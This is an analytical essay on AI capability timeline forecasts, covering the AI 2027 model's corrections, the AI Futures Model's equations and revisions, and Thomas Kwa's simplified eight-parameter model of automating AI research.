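| The rate at which doublings shorten becomes uncertain | 1 month later |
| Software's initial share of progress rises from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
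| All the May changes together | 18 months later (August 2027 to February 2029) |
| Interpolation mistake fixed | 9 months later (to November 2029) |

The separate effects of the May changes don't add up exactly to the total, partly because Lifland estimated each from only 5,000 runs. The May update also moved the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps method from December 2028 to March 2030.

Together, the corrections lowered the time-horizon method's probability of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project had offered rewards for finding errors and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe revisions of this size as normal in a young field, and stress that 30% is still a substantial chance. titotal considers the May version an improvement but thinks most of the objections still apply, especially the lack of any test against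 past data.

### Whether anyone should rely on such a model

titotal doesn't mind people building rough models. The complaint is about treating them as rigorous research and "basing life decisions on them", which titotal had seen people do with AI 2027. In physics, a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone relies on it, and titotal thinks this one has neither. titotal recommends plans that would work out tolerably under almost any timeline.

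Lifland replies that people can't avoid decisions that depend on timelines. A law degree costs a lot up front and pays off over decades, so whether to start one depends partly on when AI might do a lawyer's work. Someone who refuses to think about that has in effect assumed that it is far off. Lifland would rather use a model and intuition together than intuition alone. thezvi agrees, and thinks titotal is holding the forecast to a standard that no forecast about people and technology could meet.

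The errors could have changed some decisions but not others. Suppose someone in April 2025 would have turned down a place at law school only if a Superhuman Coder was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. They would have turned it down at 55% and accepted it at 30%, so a coding mistake and a badly modelled research process could have changed their decision. Someone who wanted to prepare for any risk above 10%, perhaps by saving more or learning about AI policy, would have done the same at either figure. titotal's warning therefore applies mainly to decisions that involve a large sacrifice and depend on the exact probability, while Lifland's defence works best for precautions that require little sacrifice.

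It is less clear that the model improved on intuition. In April 2025 Lifland's all-things-considered median was 2030, later than either of his model medians, mostly because he expected factors outside the model to cause delays. The corrections moved the results of both methods close to 2030. His judgement was therefore closer to the corrected model than the original model was, though he had not allowed for these particular errors. Kokotajlo, however, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 largely because of the model, and the corrections later moved the model's own dates in the same direction. Both cases support combining a model with judgement rather than taking a date directly from its output.

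Another objection is that a precise probability misstates a vague belief. One critic of the project's later work gives the example of a modeller who has no good reason to choose between medians of 40 and 50. Choosing 40 would suggest knowledge the modeller doesn't have, so the critic would carry both numbers through the calculation and report a range of forecasts. Even a wide probability distribution doesn't show this kind of uncertainty. Lifland's original 80% interval ran from October 2025 to 2039, which includes the corrected median, but readers couldn't tell from it that the 55% itself might be wrong by 25 percentage points.

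Lifland and Jurkovic published other people's estimates next to their own, which gave readers a better idea of how much the forecast depended on judgement than the headline year alone would have. With the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Jurkovic's median was 2027, Lifland's was 2028 and that of three professional forecasters from FutureSearch was 2032. For the gap between working with and without automatic feedback, Jurkovic estimated 3 months, Lifland 6 and FutureSearch 18.

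Ranges can also be hard to act on. If the estimate is 30% to 55%, someone whose plans would change at 40% still doesn't know what to do. One proposed rule is to choose the option with the best result under the least favourable probability in the range, but that gives a lot of influence to whoever sets the width of the range. Lifland raises a similar problem with "extreme uncertainty", which could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years or taking seriously the short timelines of people at AI companies, and these would lead to very different plans.

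The last argument for publishing is that it let other people find the errors. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that forecasts like this should go through journal peer review. thezvi replied that titotal's public critique was the peer review, and that the traditional kind is completely broken for work like this. A reader of thezvi's post objected that review normally comes before publication for a good reason, since most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before anyone had corrected it. The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to its website within weeks.

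titotal could compare the program with the write-up, and so find the interpolation mistake, only because the code was published. But titotal examined it only because the scenario had become famous, and most forecasts can't count on that kind of attention. In their first reply, in June 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that they had not had time to look closely at the part of the critique about research speed-ups, and that they did not expect the critique to move their median much. The mistake concerned those speed-ups, and they did not publish the correction until later that year. A journal's referees might also have missed it unless they ran the program. A backcast run by Lifland before publication would have revealed it.

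## The AI Futures Model: 33 parameters and the one that dominates

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model with the AI Futures Model. The old model sped up research along a curve fixed in advance, while the new one calculates the speed of research from how much coding AI can do, how many experiments a company can run and how well it chooses them. The new model first forecasts an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the old Superhuman Coder because the AI doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap. It then forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher and, finally, superintelligence, which the modellers define as AI that is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are ahead of a typical professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the model has 33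 parameters.

### Once through the equations

The calculation starts with the leading AI company's effective compute. The company divides its chips in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders.

The model then estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Cotra and Davidson based their requirements on the brain, but the AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizons. It fits the relationship between past horizons and effective compute, then extrapolates to the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The ratio d therefore applies to effective compute instead of time. If d is 0.92, each doubling of the horizon requires an 8% smaller increase in the logarithm of effective compute than the one before.

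The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. The modellers fit the curve to their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today, and make it reach 100% at the Automated Coder's level. An S-curve never reaches its upper limit, so they set the limit at 105%, which METR calls somewhat arbitrary.

The model combines the work of AI and people using the same kind of CES formula as Davidson's, but with ρ at −2 instead of −0.5, so the tasks that AI can't do limit the gains from automation more. Automating half of the tasks can multiply coding labour by at most 2.8, compared with eight in Davidson's version, and automating 90% by at most 32. Extra coders working in parallel also add less than extra speed would, so the model takes roughly the square root of the increase in labour. Multiplying coding labour by 32 therefore counts as making the coders 5.6 times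 as fast.

Faster coding produces more experiments only if there are enough chips to run them on:

experiments = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is coding speed and K is the computation available for experiments, raised to the power 0.65 because extra computation has diminishing returns. Both equal 1 at the start. ρ is about −0.155, and α determines how much research would speed up if coding labour were unlimited. The modellers' 90% interval for that speed-up runs from 2 to 201. If the speed-up is 20, making coders 5.6 times as fast produces only 1.8 times as many experiments on the same chips. With the same ρ, a speed-up of 2 would give 1.2 times as many experiments, and a speed-up of 201 would give 2.5 times as many.

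The model multiplies the number of experiments by research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It assumes that a researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues, or about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies what a researcher gets from an experiment by about 1.5. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. The company's average taste rises slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement. One METR researcher questioned extending this scale far beyond people, since an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get 50 times as much from each experiment.

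The last equation is a version of the Jones equation:

growth rate of S = taste × experiments × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, and the calculation begins again.

Once AI does all the research, this loop can speed up without more chips or better coding, but only if taste improves quickly enough. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency, S, multiplies taste by 2^m. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − β), so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. With Lifland's median values (m = 0.248 and β = 0.315), each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter instead.

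The modellers acknowledge that only some of these numbers come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The main ones, as they stood in December 2025, were:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computation and staff | Slows around 2030 | Past data, then a projection |
| Current doubling time of the 80% horizon | 5.5 months | METR's measurements, adjusted by judgement |
| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | About 125 years (Lifland) or 3 years (Kokotajlo) | Judgement |
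| d | About 0.92 | Mostly theoretical argument |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | 2 to 201 times as fast | Judgement |
| Taste of a top researcher | 3.7 times the median | Judgement |
| Growth of AI's research taste | Uncertain | How fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures |

### Two decades from one parameter

Changing d alone can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR. The formula for shrinking doublings shows why. Suppose the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, the next doubling takes 5.5 months and effective compute keeps growing at its current rate. The waits in months are:

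| d | Three-year horizon required | 125-year horizon required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 33 | 35 |
| 0.92 | 47 | 55 |
| 1 | 75 | 104 |

Raising the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to 125 delays its forecast arrival by two and a half years if d is 1, but hardly at all if d is 0.85. The difference is larger in the full model because computation grows more slowly after about 2030, so any doublings left by then take longer.

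That slowdown matters only if horizons follow effective compute rather than the calendar. One reader thought a straight line over time would be the better guide until AI is close to automating coding. Computer chips give this view slight support, since their performance followed calendar time a little more closely than cumulative investment. But Nagy and colleagues compared 62 technologies in 2013 and found that cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did.

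With d set to exactly 1, one user of the public version got a date of 2042, but Kokotajlo's settings gave 2034, five years later than his usual result. The model also accepts values above 1, which can delay the milestone indefinitely.

The next most influential inputs for the Automated Coder are the current doubling time and the required horizon. Setting d to 1 delays the forecast, but when Kokotajlo also used the doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the shorter doubling time cancelled most of the delay and he got 2030.

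The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Other inputs can also make this stage last more than six and a half years. They include how good an Automated Coder's research taste is when it arrives, how far top researchers surpass median ones, how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute slows research, and how much better than a Superhuman AI Researcher an AI must be to match experts in every field.

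The parameter d seemed to affect this later stage too. When a user raised it from 0.90 to 1, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modellers tested whether d was lengthening this gap directly. Setting d to 0.99 put the Automated Coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Lengthening the doubling time to 9.5 months instead put them in December 2039 and February 2044. The gap was four years and two months in both cases, so it probably grew because the Automated Coder arrived later, when computation was growing more slowly.

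### Why little data bears on d

In the example above, with a starting horizon of 30 minutes, the 80% horizon after a year is 2.3 hours on the exponential path and 2.5 hours with d at 0.92. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so no single measurement could distinguish the two paths. After two years the horizons are 10 and 18 hours, which might be far enough apart, but the corresponding 50% horizons are more than 40 hours, and METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours.

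Past acceleration doesn't settle whether d is below 1 either. Most of METR's longer tasks have estimated rather than measured human times, and METR notes that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Kokotajlo also leans against reading the faster trend since 2024 as a sign that d is below 1. Progress sped up on other benchmarks too, and companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They can't keep expanding it at that rate once it uses most of their training computation.

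Better measurements might not help at very long horizons, because it isn't clear what they would measure. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace somebody who gets regular feedback from a manager, or somebody who gets none. METR points out that its tasks include no back-and-forth with a person, so neither reading is correct. The modellers extrapolate an imaginary extended version of METR's test, and different versions could have different values of d.

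Another reader made a more basic objection: even if an AI that is better than people at everything must have an infinite horizon, that only describes how the horizon relates to capability, and doesn't show that AI will become capable any sooner. If an Automated Coder needs a certain level of capability, that level is the same whether the horizon grows along a straight line or a steep curve. Lifland replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence of an Automated Coder. That is reasonable if the required horizon is fixed, but somebody who chose it by imagining a straight line should raise it when they switch to a steep curve. Kokotajlo recognised the same problem in reverse, and wasn't sure he should keep his required horizon when he tried an exponential trend.

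### Where the extra years came from

With median inputs, the original AI 2027 time-horizon method put a Superhuman Coder in January 2027 on the superexponential path and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The AI Futures Model put it in December 2031, between three and five years later. The modellers divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
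| Experiments need computation as well as labour | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth of computation and staff | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The first two rows are changes to the equations, and they account for three of the five years of delay. Some of this delay comes from corrections Lifland had already made to the old program, for diminishing returns to research and for the interpolation mistake.

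New measurements account for much less of the change in dates. Horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old median inputs implied, which added 0.6 years. The modellers use only the 80% horizon, so they didn't count Claude Opus 4.5's better result at 50%. They also lowered their projections for growth in computation and staff, based partly on evidence and partly on judgement. The dates moved mainly because the forecasters changed how they model research, though newspapers reported the move as a leading forecaster's change of mind about AI.

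### Adjusting the output by judgement

Neither author accepted the model's dates unchanged. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032. He wanted to allow for unknown mistakes, as he had with the AI 2027 model, and for a possible shortage of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident the Automated Coder would arrive from 2062 to 2085.

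Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030 and widened the distribution in both directions. His intuition was that the milestone couldn't be more than five years away, but he gave more weight to the model. He also mentioned private information, which readers can't check, that pointed to an earlier date.

For the later stage, both shortened the model's forecast. Lifland raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could add computation during that stage. Lifland therefore judged the model too fast before the Automated Coder and too slow after it. These corrections partly cancel in the date of superintelligence, so that date alone doesn't show how much he changed.

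### The April revision

Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The modellers kept the same equations this time, but they switched to METR's revised task set, which showed a faster trend, and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. In December, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but the new systems continued the fast trend.

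Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the example with a 30-minute starting horizon and d at 0.92, shortening the doubling time cuts the wait from 47 months to 34. Lowering the required horizon then removes only about two more months, because the last doublings are the shortest.

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave further reasons from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion only nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also still expected automated AI research soon. Kokotajlo and colleagues reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one would arrive by then, so they gave a little weight to the fact that some people did expect it.

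### Uplift instead of time horizons

By August the modellers had become less willing to rely on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave two reasons: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The modellers added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, one based on coding uplift at AI companies and the other on the companies' revenue.

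They introduced the uplift method with a model that has only three parameters. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so AI's contribution is uplift minus one. The model assumes that this quantity doubles at a constant rate:

wait = T × log2[(U* − 1)/(U0 − 1)]

U0 is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, and T is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for U0, 20 for U* and 5 months for T. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

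Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

These dates all fall within three years of one another, whereas the dates for d span two decades. The required uplift is also easier to estimate than the required horizon. The full model implies a figure of 32, and Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because the model leaves out companies' option of using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would.

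Today's uplift is much less certain. The table's values of 1.04 and 4 come from evidence Kokotajlo considered. A METR study found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement the authors respect, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

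The doubling time comes largely from two surveys at Anthropic, which gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and, seven months later, an uplift of 4. Uplift minus one had therefore doubled about 3.6 times, from 0.25 to 3, or about once every two months. The later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt's impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

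Kokotajlo argued that employees probably exaggerate, but that this would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration were increasing significantly. However, the calculation is also sensitive to errors in the first survey's result, because that result was so close to 1. If the true uplift in September had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the corrected doubling time would be nearly five months. The surveys also weren't directly comparable, according to a footnote from the AI Futures Project. The first figure was a median among people selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean.

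### Fitting the new methods into the full model

The S-curve for coding automation has to match today's uplift, but that doesn't determine its steepness or end point. A forecaster using time horizons or revenue sets the end point by deciding how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, but one using uplift specifies how fast uplift minus one is growing, and the program calculates the end point. This growth speeds up near the milestone, so the full model is slightly superexponential, while the simple model is exponential.

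The arbitrary ceiling of 105% matters more in this version because no separate requirement fixes where the curve reaches 100%. If the ceiling were 101% and the steepness stayed the same, the curve would have to extend about 50% farther past its midpoint to reach 100%.

The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's yearly revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue was growing about tenfold a year. The modellers expected this growth to slow soon and used a median of five to seven times a year. They also had to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computation a company uses to serve customers, neither of which measures coding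 ability.

Each author combined the methods with personal weights and gave uplift the most. Time horizons are easier to measure, but Lifland and colleagues thought uplift had a clearer end point and a trend closer to exponential. Their adjusted forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
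| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier, because the AI 2027 scenario, slowed to 75% of its original pace, would reach the milestone in mid-2027. Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of the milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He suspected that AI's honesty and judgement, rather than its technical skill, might become the bottleneck. Lifland again allowed for unknown errors and a shortage of data, but he made a smaller allowance for errors than in the AI 2027 forecast because he considered the new model better tested.

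The August dates aren't fully comparable with the April ones, because the team now forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible. The team's earlier documents implied that their forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although in practice some did not.

Two changes to the program made it forecast slower AI progress. When matching past horizons to effective compute, it had assumed that AI wasn't yet speeding up research. As that became less true, the program would have underestimated how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs and predicted one too early. It had also let software improvements take effect without training a new system, which made some paths to superintelligence too fast. The AI Futures Project revised the forecasts again on 10 November 2026.

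### What three matching answers prove

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. The agreement struck him because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and it made him slightly more confident. Different inputs could have made the methods disagree. An uplift of 1.04 would have put the simple version's date in 2030, and a much longer doubling time would have put it even later.

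The modellers also did not choose the new methods for their agreement with the old one. Kokotajlo had written in December that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed, and a comment from the modellers under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* named uplift and revenue as alternatives.

But the three methods aren't independent. They use the same program, with the same compute projections and estimate of today's uplift, and differ only in how they set the requirement for an Automated Coder. They also draw on the same period of rapid progress. If that period was a temporary burst, horizons, uplift and revenue could all have risen unusually fast, and all three methods would be wrong in the same direction.

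Each method also relies on the forecaster's judgement. With time horizons and revenue, the forecaster chooses the threshold. With uplift, the full model calculates the threshold from the forecaster's own estimates of today's uplift and its growth rate. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 may find a one-year horizon or a five-month doubling time reasonable partly because of that expectation, even without calculating the date. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he chose his inputs.

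The agreement also depends on d. In the April example, with a four-month doubling time and a required horizon of one year, raising d from 0.92 to 1 lengthens the wait from 32 months to 48. If Kokotajlo had believed in exponential growth (d = 1), the time-horizon method would probably have given a noticeably later date than the other two. The agreement is therefore some evidence for his value of d, but only to the extent that his uplift and revenue inputs are sound.

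Another reason for caution is that Kokotajlo's median was 26 months earlier than Lifland's, even though both used the same program, the same three methods and mostly the same evidence. Results varied less between one person's three methods than between people, as one would expect if much of each forecast comes from the forecaster's general view of AI progress. A stronger test would have different people set the inputs for each method, without seeing one another's choices or any results.

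A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AI that matches top experts in every field hadn't converged, even though Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. The reader asked which future milestones would settle the difference. The authors agreed that the lack of convergence was concerning but didn't name any milestones.

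## Kwa's eight-parameter model: simplification as a test

It is hard to tell which parts of a 33-parameter model produce its conclusions. One way to find out is to build a much smaller model of the same process and see whether the conclusions change. Thomas Kwa, who was first author on the original time-horizon paper, tried this in a research note that METR published in February 2026. Kwa's model has eight parameters, took about 15 hours to build and write up, and forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development. Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand than the AI Futures Model and less dependent on d, which nobody can estimate well.

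### The two equations

The first equation describes software progress:

growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computation and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computation add to research. As in the AI Futures Model, β sets how quickly further improvements get harder.

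The second equation gives the automated share:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

C × S is the effective compute of the best AI, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The logarithms are natural, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR fits to its test results. v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v) raises f from 50% to 73%.

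The two equations form a loop through the term L/(1 − f). Once AI can do a task, people leave it and spread their time over the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human work. The speed-up is 1.33 when AI does 25% of the tasks, 2 at 50% and 100 at 99%. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. AI's working speed doesn't appear because Kwa assumes AI always finishes its share before people finish theirs.

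Rearranging the second equation shows why f never reaches 100%:

f/(1 − f) = (C × S/E)^v

The left side is the ratio of automated tasks to remaining ones. It is 1 when f is 50% and 99 when f is 99%, and it grows without limit as f approaches 100%, so full automation would take infinite effective compute. Raising f from 99% to 99.9% requires multiplying effective compute by about as much as raising it from 90% to 99%. Although f can't reach 100%, the speed-up has no ceiling, and it is already 1,000 when f is 99.9%.

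That ratio also equals the speed-up, or uplift, minus one. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, uplift minus one therefore doubles at regular intervals. The AI Futures Project assumed the same pattern six months later in its three-parameter uplift model.

### From 38% to 99%

Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses, taken from other timeline models and from asking around:

| Input | Value or range |
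|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of research, α/(α + ζ) | 12% to 35% |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computation | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

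The program draws the uncertain inputs at random and runs the equations forward. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, though Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date. By 2035 most simulations have at least a thousandfold gain in software efficiency and between 300 and 3,000 times as much research output as today.

Using the middle of every range gives a similar result:

| January | Share of tasks automated | Speed-up of human labour |
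|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% | 1.6 |
| 2027 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 2028 | 77% | 4.3 |
| 2029 | 89% | 8.7 |
| 2030 | 94% | 16 |
| 2031 | 97% | 30 |
| 2032 | 98% | 54 |

This run passes 99% in early 2033, when the speed-up is a hundredfold. Because labour has a small exponent (α, with a middle value of about 0.21), a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only 2.6.

### What Kwa took out

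Most of the simplifications make the forecast later, as Kwa intended:

| Removed from the larger model | Kwa's assumption | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Software growth and today's automation are direct inputs | Could go either way |
| Superexponential growth | Automation follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute | Later |
| Research taste | Early taste is part of the planning that coding involves, and later taste is left out | Later, mainly for the stages after coding is automated |
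| Full automation | f approaches 100% but never gets there | Later |
| Substitution between tasks | Extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another | Later |
| Limits on AI's speed at automated tasks | AI is never the bottleneck | Earlier |
| A ceiling on what labour alone can achieve | Unlimited labour would give unlimited research | Earlier |

Removing substitution has a large effect near full automation. When AI does 99% of the tasks, the speed-up in Kwa's model is 100, while the larger model's formula allows up to 1,000.

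Kwa lists the last change as the only one that makes the date earlier. The assumption about AI's speed seems to do so too, since the larger model has AI start out only somewhat faster than people at a newly automated task. This assumption may also leave out a real constraint, which is how much AI labour the available chips can supply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes that constraint, while using the same Jones equation and also assuming that AI never automates all research. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people, and in 80% of simulations the supply of AI labour is a tighter limit than the range of tasks AI can do. Kwa's model has no such limit, although its supply of chips keeps growing.

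The AI Futures modellers had avoided Kwa's formula for combining labour and computation because it allows infinite progress when only one of them is infinite. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to computation changes only 10- to 100-fold in the years that matter, so the formula's behaviour at infinity hardly affects the forecast. A reader's test supports this. Switching to a formula in which the scarcer input sets the pace of research delayed 99% automation by perhaps two years. The reader had expected a much bigger change because economists usually treat such bottlenecks as crucial.

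### Which inputs move the date

Kwa varied one input at a time while drawing the others at random. The date depended most on v and β, and the other inputs had modest effects.

The amount of effective compute needed depends strongly on v. Going from 37.5% automation to 99% raises the ratio of automated to remaining tasks 165-fold, from 0.6 to 99. By the rearranged equation, effective compute must then grow by a factor of 165^(1/v), which is about 2,000 if 1/v is 1.5, two million if it is 2.85 and two billion if it is 4.2.

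β determines how much software progress the extra research buys. Each doubling of cumulative research brings 1/β doublings of software efficiency, so it brings more than three doublings when β is 0.3 and only one when β is 1.

Labour's share matters little, even though automation affects research only through labour, because labour and computation both grow so fast. In the run with middle values, labour grows about 700-fold by early 2033, counting the speed-up from automation, and computation grows about 260-fold. Raising labour's share from 12% to 35% gives more weight to the input that grows somewhat faster, which adds about a fifth to research output that has by then grown almost 200-fold.

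The analysis doesn't cover the initial rate of software progress, which Kwa fixed at fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that run from 1.5-fold a year for small systems, through 2.5-fold for the initial training of the largest ones, to tenfold for all stages of training together. With middle values for everything else, the date moves only to late 2033 at a rate of 2.5-fold and to late 2032 at tenfold.

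The rate matters more than this suggests, because it is linked to β. Cunningham and colleagues show that if research effort and software efficiency have both been growing steadily, the return to research is the growth rate of software divided by that of research. In Kwa's model that return is 1/β, so slower software progress from the same research implies a higher β. Before AI's help, research in the model grows about 2.2-fold a year, which implies a β of about 0.88 if software improves 2.5-fold a year and 0.35 if it improves tenfold. Both values are inside Kwa's range. Changing the rate and β together gives spring 2035 for the slower rate and early 2030 for the faster one, a difference of five years instead of one.

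Tadepalli's results also suggest that the rate should be given as a range. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress can sustain its own acceleration, more than all the other inputs combined. Existing estimates of the rate may also be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from years when computation was also growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have needed bigger computers. Correcting for that would raise β and delay the predicted date.

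The reader who tested the bottleneck then set β to 10^12, an absurd value that stops software progress completely. The model still gave 99% automation by 2045. In the model, larger computers alone would eventually automate almost all AI research, even with the algorithms of January 2026. This is because the second equation converts effective compute into automation regardless of where the compute came from. The reader didn't know how to judge whether the curve for that conversion was plausible. Kwa agreed that its shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

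Kwa chose the curve because it is the simplest function that stays between 0 and 1, and because it seems natural for each step in capability to automate a constant fraction of the work that people still do. Neither reason is evidence that automation of the last few per cent of AI research will follow the same curve as the first 40%.

### Whether every reasonable model gives a date before 2036

After trying different versions of the model, Kwa expects every reasonable model to put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress "hits a wall" or somebody slows it on purpose. In the sensitivity analysis, a β of 0.9 still gives 2034, and the median reaches 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. Kwa inferred that a later date would need both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

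By those figures, slow automation is enough even without the diminishing returns. The value of 3.6 is well inside Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2. David Rein, whose opinion Kwa quotes, would have started the range at 2.1, which would make slow automation more likely. The model therefore allows dates after 2036 even if progress does not hit a wall.

The model's milestone also differs from the one in the claim. A Superhuman AI Researcher requires full automation, which never happens in Kwa's model. If the last 1% of tasks includes deciding which experiments are worth running, an AI could pass Kwa's threshold and still depend on people for the most important decisions.

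The exception for hitting a wall covers much of what people with later forecasts expect. Kwa uses "a wall" to mean something like slower growth in computation and staff from about 2030, no breakthroughs in how AI systems are built, and companies finding nothing new worth spending resources on. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* extrapolates AI's economic impact instead of its test results, which gives about a decade until AI can do all remote work, and forecasts that the trend will slow. It also gives much more weight to shortages of computation for experiments and of real-world data. The reader's two-year delay partly addresses the shortage of computation, but Kwa's model has no term for data, so it can't account for a data shortage. Someone who accepts the model but expects data to run short could reasonably still forecast a date after 2036.

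### What the agreement shows

Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications", and the medians are close. Lifland's settings for the larger model had given late 2030 for an Automated Coder, and his adjusted forecast was mid-2032. Kwa's milestone of 99% automation of AI research is harder in that it includes more than coding, but easier in that it stops short of 100%.

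The simplified model shows that a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't require superexponential time horizons or an AI with superhuman research taste, so rejecting both ideas is not enough to dismiss such dates. This matters because d was the most disputed number in the larger model.

Comparing Kwa's model with the larger one can't test the parts that Kwa kept. Both models use the Jones equation, and both assume that automation follows an S-curve as the logarithm of effective compute grows. Kwa also approximated the larger model's projection of computation after 2030 and took other guesses from existing models. If computation grows more slowly than both models assume, or the S-curve is wrong, both dates will be wrong in the same direction.

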